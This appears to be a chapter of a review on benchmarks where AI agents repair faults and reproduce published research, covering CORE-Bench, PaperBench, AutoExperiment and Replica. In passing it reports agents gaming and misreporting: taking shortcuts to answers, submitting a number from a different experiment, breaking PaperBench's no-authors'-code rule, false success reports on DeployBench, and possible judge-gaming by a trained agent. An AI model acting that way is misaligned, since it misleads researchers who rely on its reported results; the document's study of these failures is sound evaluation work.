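The scores without guidance suggest that current agents can repair many silent faults when the relevant code is short and the mistake is familiar. It is harder to say why the guided version is more difficult, because the length of the job, the amount of code and the grading all changed at once. The researchers also chose each version for its low Muse Spark score, which could exaggerate the difficulty for that model. Nemotron's score dropped the most, even though its results played no part in the choice. Still, with ten tasks per version and one run of each procedure, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

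### When nobody says there is a fault

An agent in SilentTrain Bench knows that the code contains a fault, whereas a researcher with a plausible result usually doesn't know and has to decide whether to look for one. Testing that decision requires both correct and faulty code, because otherwise an agent that always reported a bug would get a perfect score.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra read scientific programs written by another model, without running them. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the 81 faulty program steps and 19.8% of the 150 correct ones. If one step in ten were faulty, about three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. The labels are imperfect, because some of the flags on supposedly correct code pointed to real departures from the instructions, and the tests may have rejected some correct programs.

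An agent can also flag faulty code for the wrong reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) therefore also checks the explanation. Its researchers planted 65 defects in a software toolkit and made 69 harmless changes for comparison. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects. Its co-lead reviewer stopped 46 of these, and a language model judged that 44 of those rejections were for the planted defect.

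### Why repairs of silent faults are hard to grade

As a first check on a crash fix, a grader can run the program again. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that silent faults have no universal criterion of correctness, because the right output depends on the function, the data and the context.

The faulty learning-rate schedule shows why patches are hard to grade. The original programmer might have fixed it by moving the command out of the batch loop. An agent could instead change the interval from 30 to 3,000, which is equally correct for 100 batches per epoch. A grader that compared the two patches line by line would reject the agent's version. Checking only the final accuracy would avoid that mistake, but the grader might then also accept a patch that holds the learning rate at 0.01 throughout, which could recover much of the lost accuracy without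 restoring the intended experiment. If a fault reduces accuracy by less than a change of random seed does, a single run cannot show whether the patch worked.

A better grader would check that the learning rate is 0.1 in epoch 1, 0.01 in epoch 31 and 0.001 in epoch 61. This check accepts both correct patches, rejects the constant rate and requires no training. But whoever writes the test has to know that the schedule is at fault and what it was meant to do. That is easy if the benchmark's builders planted the fault, but if it comes from a project's history, they may first have to work out what the original programmer intended.

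## Rerunning published code to recover its results

In CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton University released in September 2024, an agent reruns a published paper's code and answers questions about the output. This makes grading easier because, for every task, somebody has already run the correct code and kept the output. The answers only have to agree with what the code produces, so the benchmark does not test whether the numbers printed in the paper are right.

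### Ninety papers from CodeOcean

Checking whether one paper's code still works can take a few hours, so checking a hundred papers chosen at random is impractical. Siegel and colleagues therefore used CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their work in capsules that visitors can rerun on the site. Each capsule contains the code, the data and instructions for setting up the software environment.

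The researchers selected 90 of 5,090 capsules, with 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Half are for developing agents and half for testing them. All the code is in Python or R. It had to come with a README, start with a fairly simple command, work on the researchers' own machines, finish within 45 minutes, and produce clearly labelled results that hardly vary between runs.

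The 90 papers have 181 questions in total, with one to eight per paper. Some ask for a number in the text output, such as a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10. Others require the agent to read a figure, for example to find the correlation between two variables in a plot of kitchen air quality. Each paper has at least one question whose answer an agent is unlikely to guess, and an agent passes only if it answers all of that paper's questions correctly.

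The table shows GPT-4o's 2024 results at the three difficulty levels in two scaffolds, AutoGPT and CORE-Agent. AutoGPT is a general-purpose scaffold, and CORE-Agent adds hints for this benchmark and a check on the answer format.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | CORE-Agent | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers | 60.0% | 35.6% |
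| Medium | A Dockerfile and instructions | Run one Docker command, find the answers | 57.8% | 37.8% |
| Hard | Code, data and a README | Install the software, work out the command, run it, find the answers | 21.5% | 6.7% |

CORE-Agent failed 40% of the tasks in which the code's output was already provided. At this level it answered 88% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of the questions about figures, where it often opened the wrong figure. Its success rate barely fell when it also had to run a prepared container, but fell another 36 points when it had to install the software and find the right command itself.

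### The accepted range for answers that vary

Most of the answers are the same on every run, but 17 of the 181 questions ask for values that change. Siegel and colleagues ran each capsule three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of reference runs, and s is their standard deviation. The factor t, from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, widens the range when there are few runs to estimate s from. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for variation in the new run, and 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the mean. If results are normally distributed, a range calculated this way contains the next result 95% of the time.

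For three runs, t is about 4.30, so the range is the mean plus or minus 4.97s. If a classifier's accuracy is 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 in the three runs, the mean is 0.81 and s is 0.01, so the grader accepts anything from 0.76 to 0.86. That range is wide enough that an agent that used a slightly wrong setting and got 0.77 would pass. With ten runs and the same mean and s, the range would be less than half as wide, from about 0.786 to 0.834.

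The formula is useless for results that vary a lot. The researchers rejected one capsule that gave a probability of 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next. The range for these two runs is about −3.4 to 4.6, so the grader would accept any probability.

The other 164 questions have the opposite problem. If all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in the twelfth decimal place counts as wrong.

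### From 22% to 78%

The 21.5% score on the hardest level is an average of three runs. The project's website, Princeton University's *CORE*, lists 22.2%, or 10 of the 45 test tasks. GPT-4o solved 14 of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only four in all three.

Agents often got stuck on software versions. In one task, GPT-4o found the right package, network-diffusion, and installed version 0.14.4, but the script imports a class that worked only in version 0.6. The agent searched the web for the right version but reached its limit of $4 per task before finding it. A higher limit would probably not have helped much, since raising it to $10 increased GPT-4o's score on the training tasks only from 26% to 31%.

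By late 2025, the Princeton group was running CORE-Bench as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models in standard scaffolds. The group had rebuilt CORE-Agent on smolagents, a Hugging Face library. The leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.1% for the older Opus 4.1. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and it scored 77.8%.

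Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, compared the two scaffolds in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's four-task lead in CORE-Agent could be chance, but Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. According to the leaderboard's page on the scaffold, *Claude Code*, that run also cost less, at $87 compared with $153 and $169 for the two runs that scored 42.2%.

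Kapoor was unsure of the reason. He suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weak models but hindered strong ones.

Company scaffolds do not always have this advantage. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tested Claude Code and Codex on a different set of tasks. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than METR's default scaffolds. The large gain on CORE-Bench may therefore be due as much to the weaknesses of CORE-Agent as to the strengths of Claude Code.

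### The grading errors

Carlini also noticed that the grader had rejected some correct answers. Kapoor and his colleagues spent three days checking and found problems in nine tasks. In some, the three reference runs had agreed exactly, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by tiny floating-point rounding errors. In others, the question was ambiguous and the agent had chosen a reasonable reading that the researchers had not expected. They checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight of these tasks by hand and accepted all of them. They dropped the ninth because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer exists.

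This raised the score to 95% in Kapoor's account and 95.5% on the leaderboard, which is 42 of the remaining 44 tasks. One of the two failures involved a dependency problem, and in the other the agent did not identify the right results. Opus 4.5 had failed ten tasks, so accepting eight of them and dropping one should have left one failure, not two. One of those nine tasks had probably already counted as a pass.

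The team then declared the benchmark solved. However, it had regraded only one agent, so comparing 42% with 95% mixes two effects. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78% under the same grading, and the corrections then raised it to 95%. Some of those corrections might also have raised the 42% score.

Kapoor points out that nobody could easily have found these errors in 2024. When the best agent passes a fifth of the tasks, a wrongly rejected answer is hard to spot among the real failures. Once an agent passes four-fifths of them, faulty grading may account for most of the remaining failures.

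### Right answers without a rerun

The 2025 corrections could hardly have lowered the score, because the team was looking for correct answers that the grader had rejected. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up study published in June 2026, also examined answers that the grader had accepted. Its researchers read the agents' logs, partly with the help of language models, to check whether each agent had followed a sound process and actually computed its answer.

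In 20 tasks, an agent could get the answer from something already in the repository, without rerunning the analysis. In one, the agent only had to count the rows in a data file where a certain column was TRUE. In another task, the agent had to name the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess because a common plotting library always assigns colours in the same order.

The researchers still kept a task when an agent ran only the part of the code it needed, as long as the answer came from that run. This is sensible for a test of whether an agent can recover a particular result, though running part of the code does not reproduce the paper.

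The researchers also found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. For one task, three reference runs had given the same answer. After several agents failed it without making any visible mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. Another task's answer depended on whether the agent used Python 3.6, as the paper did, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries.

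The study found problems in 31 of the benchmark's 45 tasks, including four that had both an error and a shortcut. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added new ones to create the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1. They also widened the accepted range slightly so that floating-point differences no longer matter, and accepted unrounded values where the reference answer was rounded.

### Scores on the revised and new tasks

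Agents' scores did not fall on v1.1, which suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for their high scores. The best agent passed all 39 tasks, and the fifth best passed 38. The researchers also built a separate set of 19 tasks, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), to see whether the agents' success extended beyond the main benchmark. The best agent there passed every task, and the fifth best passed 17.

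EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies how people evaluate AI, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest possible. To test the first part, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* uses a measure from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). If the best agent's score is s₁ and the fifth best's is s₅, they count as indistinguishable if

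s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

The measure is an ordinary comparison of two proportions, except that m is the square root of the number of tasks, so the 39 tasks count as only about six. The difference on v1.1 is 0.026, within the measure's limit of 0.124. On the OOD tasks the difference is 0.105, and the limit is 0.288.

This is a very lenient test. If the best agent passes all 39 tasks, a fifth agent that passed only 25 would still count as indistinguishable from it. The conclusion does not depend on this leniency, since both differences also pass the ordinary test with the full number of tasks. But the OOD set has only 19 tasks, so two agents could differ noticeably in ability without a clear difference in their scores on it.

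### Cost and reliability

Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both passed 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex, at a lower reasoning setting, cost about 60% less. Token counts are a poor measure of cost, partly because model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Codex uses this discount heavily, while CORE-Agent doesn't use it.

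To study reliability, the researchers repeated runs and asked agents how confident they were in their answers. More accurate agents were also more consistent in their results and in the time and money they used. Agents were systematically underconfident, and their confidence often distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. They were less confident when more commands had failed during a run, although they usually still got the right answer.

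This looks like the reverse of DeployBench, where most reports of success were false. The difference may come from the tasks more than the agents. An agent that always reports 85% confidence is underconfident on a benchmark where it passes 97% of the tasks and overconfident on one where it passes half. Accuracy this high also leaves few wrong answers to recognise, so the finding about chance rests on little evidence.

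Updating an agent's scaffold can change its score more than switching to a new model. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate on v1.1 with version 0.122 of the Codex scaffold than with version 0.130, where it ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much output. A reported score should therefore include the scaffold's version number as well as its name.

### Model or scaffold

To separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, the researchers ran Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds each, chosen from CORE-Agent, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source coding scaffold). They collected 390 logs and had a language model classify the causes of all 56 failures.

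The best and the worst results both came from the CORE-Agent scaffold, in which Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks and GPT-5.4 failed 19. GPT-5.4 passed each of those 19 tasks in at least one other scaffold, and it failed only two tasks in Codex. Judging from the logs, CORE-Agent appears to have ended some of GPT-5.4's attempts early. In one task, for example, it ended the attempt because of the format of the model's output, before the intended analysis had run.

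Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent, up from 42.2% in 2025. Both the tasks and the grading had changed, and it is unknown how much each contributed to the rise. Still, the rise is another reason not to treat the original difference between 42% and 78% as a fixed property of the two scaffolds. Opus 4.5 also scored 82.1% in OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it passed in one scaffold and failed in the other.

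The same model also worked differently in the two scaffolds. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 read its answer from an image of a figure 62% of the time, compared with 3% in Claude Code, where it more often took the number from the text output or calculated it. Answers read from figures were correct 93% of the time after a clean run of the code, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code.

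Repairing the original code worked much better than rewriting it. Agents that found and fixed the cause of a failure succeeded in 95% of 269 cases, while those that wrote their own version succeeded in 68% of 59. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so differences in paper difficulty don't fully explain it. But agents may have turned to rewriting only when an attempt was already going badly, which would make rewriting look worse than it is.

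In one task, a PyTorch program crashed because the test machine's folder names were too long for the channels through which its 16 data-loading processes communicate. GPT-5.4 found the cause in both Codex and OpenCode, set the number of extra processes to zero and got the right answer. In CORE-Agent it never reached the crash, because links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

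Opus 4.6 made the same repair in Claude Code and calculated the right value, but the 45-minute time limit expired before it submitted the answer. Codex and OpenCode had the same limit, while CORE-Agent had five hours. The other scaffolds could retry up to three times and CORE-Agent once. The comparison therefore tests each scaffold together with its limits, and some failed runs would probably have succeeded with another hour.

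### Twenty papers with and without an agent

An agent with a high score may not save a researcher time, because the researcher still has to check and correct its work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* tests this with a small randomised experiment. Five of its authors, all with a master's degree in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. Ten were award-winning machine-learning papers and ten social-science papers from a collection by the Institute for Replication. Nobody worked on a paper they had seen during selection.

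Each person attempted ten papers, five alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours. When working alone, they could search the web but not use generative AI. The agent worked without asking permission for each step, but was told to stop and ask for help if it could not get past an error in two or three attempts.

Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the researchers estimated the effect of the agent with a model that allows for both:

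log(duration) = α + β × (1 if working alone) + paper effect + person effect + error

They estimated β at 0.75. Because the model uses logarithms, sessions without the agent lasted about e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as long. The published standard error of 0.092 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 2.5. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of those with it did.

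The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions after a person started it. In the other six, people helped with problems such as a wrong choice of dataset or hyperparameters. All 25 evaluations mentioned environment setup as a step where the agent was useful. For one paper it rebuilt an old set of Python packages, and for another it went back to R 4.0.3 after newer versions failed repeatedly.

| Result compared with the paper | With the agent | Alone |
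|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
| Within the prediction interval of three runs | 3 | 4 |
| Failure | 7 | 10 |

The target in this experiment was the number printed in the paper, unlike in CORE-Bench. Sessions with the agent produced three more matches than sessions without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment is much better evidence of a gain in speed than of a gain in accuracy. Five of the ten sessions that failed without the agent ran out of time.

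The participants knew which condition they were in and were studying the benefit of agents, so they may have unintentionally worked harder with the agent. Most researchers today also have some AI help, so a ban on all generative AI is an artificial comparison. However, the experiment counts the whole session as the user's time. The user can do something else while the agent works alone, so the saving in human effort may be more than half. But the user loses the understanding of the code and data that comes from doing the work by hand.

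### How far "solved" extends

The June study supports the December 2025 claim better than the original score did, because several agents still passed nearly every task after the shortcuts were removed and the grading was corrected. They could install old Python and R software, find the right script and report the requested values, at least for code that somebody had recently run successfully.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for relying on CodeOcean, which favours projects that are already reproducible. Outside such collections, reproduction often fails even when authors share their code. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2022 challenge in which volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. In six cases, they failed even after talking to the authors.

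Scores also depend on the machine the agent is given. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 97% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 but only 51% in DeployBench, where it used a different scaffold and had to set up everything from the GPU driver up.

Since every CORE-Bench paper is reproducible, an agent never has to conclude that a result cannot be recovered. An agent that always finds some way to produce a number is at no disadvantage, though Matter's experiments with unobtainable packages suggest that this habit is dangerous elsewhere. In REPRO-BENCH, a benchmark of social-science papers, agents instead rate from 1 to 4 how well a paper's main findings can be reproduced. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes performance on it as still low.

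The randomised experiment did include papers that might not be reproducible, but it had no verified answers for them. In several sessions the agent's result differed from the paper's, and the researchers could not be certain whether the agent, the code or the paper was at fault.

The 45-minute limit also excludes much of machine learning. Kapoor says real attempts may be harder than the benchmark, partly because of this limit and partly because CORE-Bench requires only a few results rather than the whole paper. In one session of the experiment, the agent estimated that training all 40 of a paper's models would take more than ten days, and the participant agreed to use the trained models that the authors had released. This was reasonable, but it can confirm only that those models get the reported scores, not that the training code would produce them again.

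## Reconstructing settings and code that are missing

CORE-Bench gives agents each paper's original code, which contains many settings that the paper omits. An agent given only the paper, or the paper and part of the code, has to work out the missing settings itself.

### What a paper leaves open

Suppose a paper reports that a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.72 with default settings. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the default was 10 trees until version 0.22 raised it to 100. A reader therefore needs the library's version number to know how many trees the researchers used.

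Papers can also omit details of preprocessing and data splits. The researchers may have removed duplicate messages or converted the text to lower case without mentioning it. If they kept 20% of the messages for testing, they could have picked them at random or taken the most recent ones. A random split may put near-copies of the same message in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

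A single training run can give several results, depending on when it stops and which epoch's model is reported. Suppose a neural network has validation F1 scores of 0.68, 0.71, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69 after its first five epochs. A researcher who stops at the first drop and keeps the best model will report 0.71. If she trains for all five epochs, she will report 0.72 for the best model or 0.69 for the last.

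The evaluation script can also change the score. If a language model gives readable answers to 95 of 100 questions and gets 90 right, its accuracy is 90% when the script counts unreadable answers as mistakes and 94.7% when it leaves them out. Five such choices with three options each allow 3⁵ = 243 experiments. Many may give similar results, but it is hard to know in advance which choices matter.

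Experienced researchers fill many of these gaps without noticing. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) calls this tacit knowledge and divides it by how an agent could recover it. Some decisions become clear from the code of related papers, for example when a method reuses another paper's module. Others, such as standard preprocessing, are conventions that an agent can infer only from many implementations. An agent can discover the rest only by running the code and looking at the training logs. Without internet access or the means to run experiments, an agent may therefore fail even if it understands the paper well.

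SUPER avoided much of this problem by spelling out in its tasks decisions that had been left unstated. Without these additions, a failure may be due to the agent or to the paper. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite social-science analyses from the papers alone and found failures of both kinds.

### Twelve analyses of the same stars

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unstated choices can change a result. The researchers had agents reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues on stars near the centre of the Milky Way that contain few heavy elements.

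In every run, the agents confirmed the paper's main finding, that these stars are concentrated towards the centre. But they could not at first reproduce its figure for how widely the stars are spread, about 2.70 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years). They also selected nearly 30,000 stars when they followed the published criteria, although Rix and colleagues had used 18,000 to 20,000.

The researchers identified three open choices: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the sky close to the plane of the galaxy (two options), and whether to correct a known error in the distance measurements (two options). They specified all 12 combinations in advance and ran every one. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one of them matched the published value.

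The correction looks tiny but has a large effect. The Gaia space telescope measures a star's parallax, which is the shift in its apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Astronomers measure parallax in milliarcseconds, of which there are 3.6 million in a degree, and calculate the distance with a simple formula:

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 / parallax in milliarcseconds

A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 appears to be 8 kiloparsecs away. The correction adds 0.02 to the parallax, which puts the star at 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9 kiloparsecs, more than a kiloparsec closer.

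Rix and colleagues included this correction in their paper, with a reference. The agents read it but did not connect it to the calculation of the spread until the twelve analyses showed its effect. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that agents can find a fact and still miss its relevance to a later step.

It also means the range from 2.16 to 3.53 overstates how much the paper left unspecified. Wang and colleagues treat all twelve analyses as scientifically plausible, but six did not use a correction that the paper contains. The range of the other six would be a better measure.

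The match with 2.70 is also weak evidence that the agents found the original method. Twelve results spread evenly over this range would be about 0.12 apart, so any published value in the range would be within about 0.06 of one of them.

Wang and colleagues examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. Eleven left open at least one choice that an agent would have to make to get from the public data to the reported number. One, for example, did not specify how many angular bins to divide the data into. The standard is strict, since a paper fails even if the missing choice hardly affects the result. Some of the listed problems may come from faulty text extraction, such as a "1,0243" that probably meant 1024³, although a human expert reviewed every item the researchers kept.

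The preprint itself has a placeholder where the names and versions of the language models should be, so a reader cannot tell which models missed the correction.

### Removing functions from working code

A benchmark can control how much is missing by starting with complete code and deleting parts of it. AutoExperiment, presented by Kim and colleagues at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, does this with 85 functions from the code of four papers. Each task removes n functions, which the agent has to rewrite from the paper before it runs the experiment.

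Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 36.5% when one function was missing and 9.6% when two were missing. Most models hardly ever succeeded when five were missing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

If the functions were independent problems of equal difficulty, an agent that wrote one correctly 36.5% of the time would write two correctly 0.365² ≈ 13% of the time, and five about 0.6% of the time. The observed rate for two is slightly lower than 13%. In SUPER, by contrast, agents completed more full tasks than they would have if the steps were independent.

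A plausible reason is that each deletion also removes information about the other missing functions. If only the loss function is missing, the agent can see what data that function receives and how the training program uses the result. If the function that prepares the data is missing too, the agent has to work out what data it should pass to the loss function. But the tasks come from only four papers, so the difference between 13% and 9.6% may mean little.

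Agents that could run their code and react to the output sometimes did better than models that followed a fixed procedure. Running the code helps with errors that stop the program, such as mismatched array shapes. It helps less with a slightly wrong loss function that runs normally, because Kim and colleagues remove the numerical results from the paper, so the agent has no target to compare its own results with.

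Repeated attempts also helped. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five does. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

Pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 36.5%, this gives 90%. The real figure must be lower if some tasks are harder than others, because extra attempts at a nearly impossible task rarely succeed. Kim and colleagues did find a large gap between Pass@1 and Pass@5. A researcher benefits from five attempts only if she can tell which one is right, and they take the gap as a reason to develop verifiers for this kind of work.

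The 5% tolerance also lets some wrong code pass. If the original accuracy is 0.80, the grader accepts anything from 0.76 to 0.84. An agent could leave out a part of the loss function that adds one percentage point of accuracy and still pass.

### How PaperBench adds up partial success

In PaperBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, agents have to replicate 20 papers and write all the code themselves. The papers are among those selected for special attention at ICML 2024, another leading machine-learning conference. Agents may search the web, but they may not use the authors' code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of 646 attempts had broken this rule and gave them a score of zero.

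PaperBench gives agents the paper along with clarifications from its authors. This makes the grading fairer, but it tests the ability to fill in missing details less than giving them the paper alone would.

A complete replication takes an expert at least several days, so most agents would probably have scored zero on a test that accepted only complete replications. Starace and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. They divided each replication into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, each graded pass or fail.

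Each requirement is one of three types. Code Development covers whether the code appears to be correct, Execution covers whether a particular step ran, and Result Match covers whether the output supports a result in the paper. Some Result Match requirements don't involve an exact number. One, for example, is that removing a certain term lowers the average F1 in every setup.

Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance, and related requirements form groups. A group's score is the weighted average of the scores inside it:

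group score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The groups also have weights, and the same formula combines them into larger groups until a single score remains.

Here is a small invented rubric for a paper that introduces a new text classifier. The agent has written good code, but its script crashes before training because a package is missing.

| Group and its weight | Requirement | Type | Weight in group | Score |
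|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier (1) | The loss function follows the paper | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| New classifier (1) | The preprocessing follows the paper | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with the old classifier (2) | The code for the comparison is correct | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison with the old classifier (2) | Both classifiers have trained on all three datasets | Execution | 1 | 0 |
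| Comparison with the old classifier (2) | The new classifier has a higher F1 on each dataset | Result Match | 2 | 0 |

The scores add up as follows:

New classifier: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2 = 1

Comparison: (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.25

Whole paper: (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 3 = 0.5

The agent scores 50% without training either classifier. Starace and colleagues chose this design so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve, and it helps distinguish an agent that has done half the work from one that has done nothing. But a researcher can't tell from this attempt whether the new classifier is better, and the code may contain faults that only running it would reveal.

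In *EXP-Bench* (Kon et al., 2026), agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects of an experiment, such as its design or the correctness of the code, but only 0.5% of their experiments were complete and could run.

PaperBench rubrics contain from 94 to 2,551 entries, counting both individual requirements and the groups they belong to. Every paper counts equally in the final average, so a requirement in a short rubric usually affects the score much more than one in a long rubric.

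### The judge and the scores

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours. Starace and colleagues therefore use a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which costs about $66 per attempt. It grades each requirement separately and normally reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, so it may miss code in other files.

Measured against the decisions of human experts, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The more expensive model o1 reached 0.84 and agreed with the experts on 84% of requirements. Random mistakes at this rate would largely cancel out over thousands of requirements, but a consistent tendency to accept code that merely looks right would make every agent seem better than it is.

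The best agent in the original tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The human score is the best of three attempts, so a typical attempt scored lower. These results are now out of date, and the comparison between people and o1 is rough because it covers only three papers.

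The scripts that agents submitted ran for 5.5 minutes on average, although the limit was 12 hours. Some experiments are small, but such short runs suggest that many scripts left out much of the work or stopped early.

A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the Code Development requirements and doesn't run any code. o1 scored 43.4% on this version. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the code score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). An agent's ability to write plausible code for a paper is therefore a poor guide to whether it will obtain the paper's results.

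LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 63.5% on the benchmark by Starace and colleagues for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is unclear whether this is a Code-Dev score, so it is weak evidence of how well current models do on the full test. If it is a Code-Dev score, it should be compared with o1's 43.4%, not the original best of 21.0%.

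### Replicating one figure in an hour

Replica, which the company Inherent presented in August 2026, provides more detailed evidence about 2026 models. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find a figure showing results, and they removed that figure from the paper. They then checked every task by hand.

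The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, an hour, and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. It has to run the experiment and draw the missing figure. Many experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent is asked to produce the most faithful smaller version it can. It must decide, for example, whether to use a smaller model, less data or fewer repetitions.

Such a version may support the paper's claim, but it is not a full replication. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for agents that reproduce conference papers, permits toy experiments only when the real setup is unavailable or infeasible and requires agents to label them as toys.

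Replica's grading takes two steps. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric for the task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the paper's claims and not on details such as the range of an axis. GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's code, its log and both figures, and it can rerun the code. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
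- how well the result supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used the available computing power
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

The final score is the average of the five scores, so an agent could get zero for implementing the experiment and still score up to 0.8. In practice, a judge that detected the problem would probably lower other scores too.

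Falck and colleagues asked 20 experts, who had or were working towards a PhD, to rank attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two rankings order each pair of attempts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 is what one would expect by chance. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.30. Assuming no ties, the judge and an expert ordered about 60% of pairs the same way, and two experts about 65%. Two runs of the judge agreed on about 83% of pairs (τ = 0.66).

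These figures probably understate the judge's agreement with people on ordinary tasks. Falck and colleagues chose the tasks where their judge's rankings differed most from a simpler judge's, and these may be unusually hard to rank. Still, the simpler judge reached 0.15, so there is only weak evidence that task-specific rubrics bring the judge closer to human opinion. There is stronger evidence that they make it more consistent.

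### Faraday against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues also used Replica to train an agent called Faraday. It is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and can hand coding work to GPT-5.5 in Codex. They trained it on 242 of the tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They left the other 68 tasks, which come from papers that apply AI to science, out of training.

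Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks. Faraday's average lead on the held-out tasks was a modest 6% over Opus 4.8 and 8% over GPT-5.5.

The gain seems to come from training and not just from combining two models. Before training, Qwen had the same access to GPT-5.5 and was the weakest agent in the comparison. Improving GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds also did little to close the gap.

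The same company built the tasks, the judge and the agent, Faraday, and it trained Faraday on scores from the kind of judge that later evaluated it. Faraday never saw the rubrics, but it could have learned what this judge tends to score highly, which may differ from good replication. Falck and colleagues also disclose that they or people they know wrote some of the 100 papers, though all the papers went through the same process.

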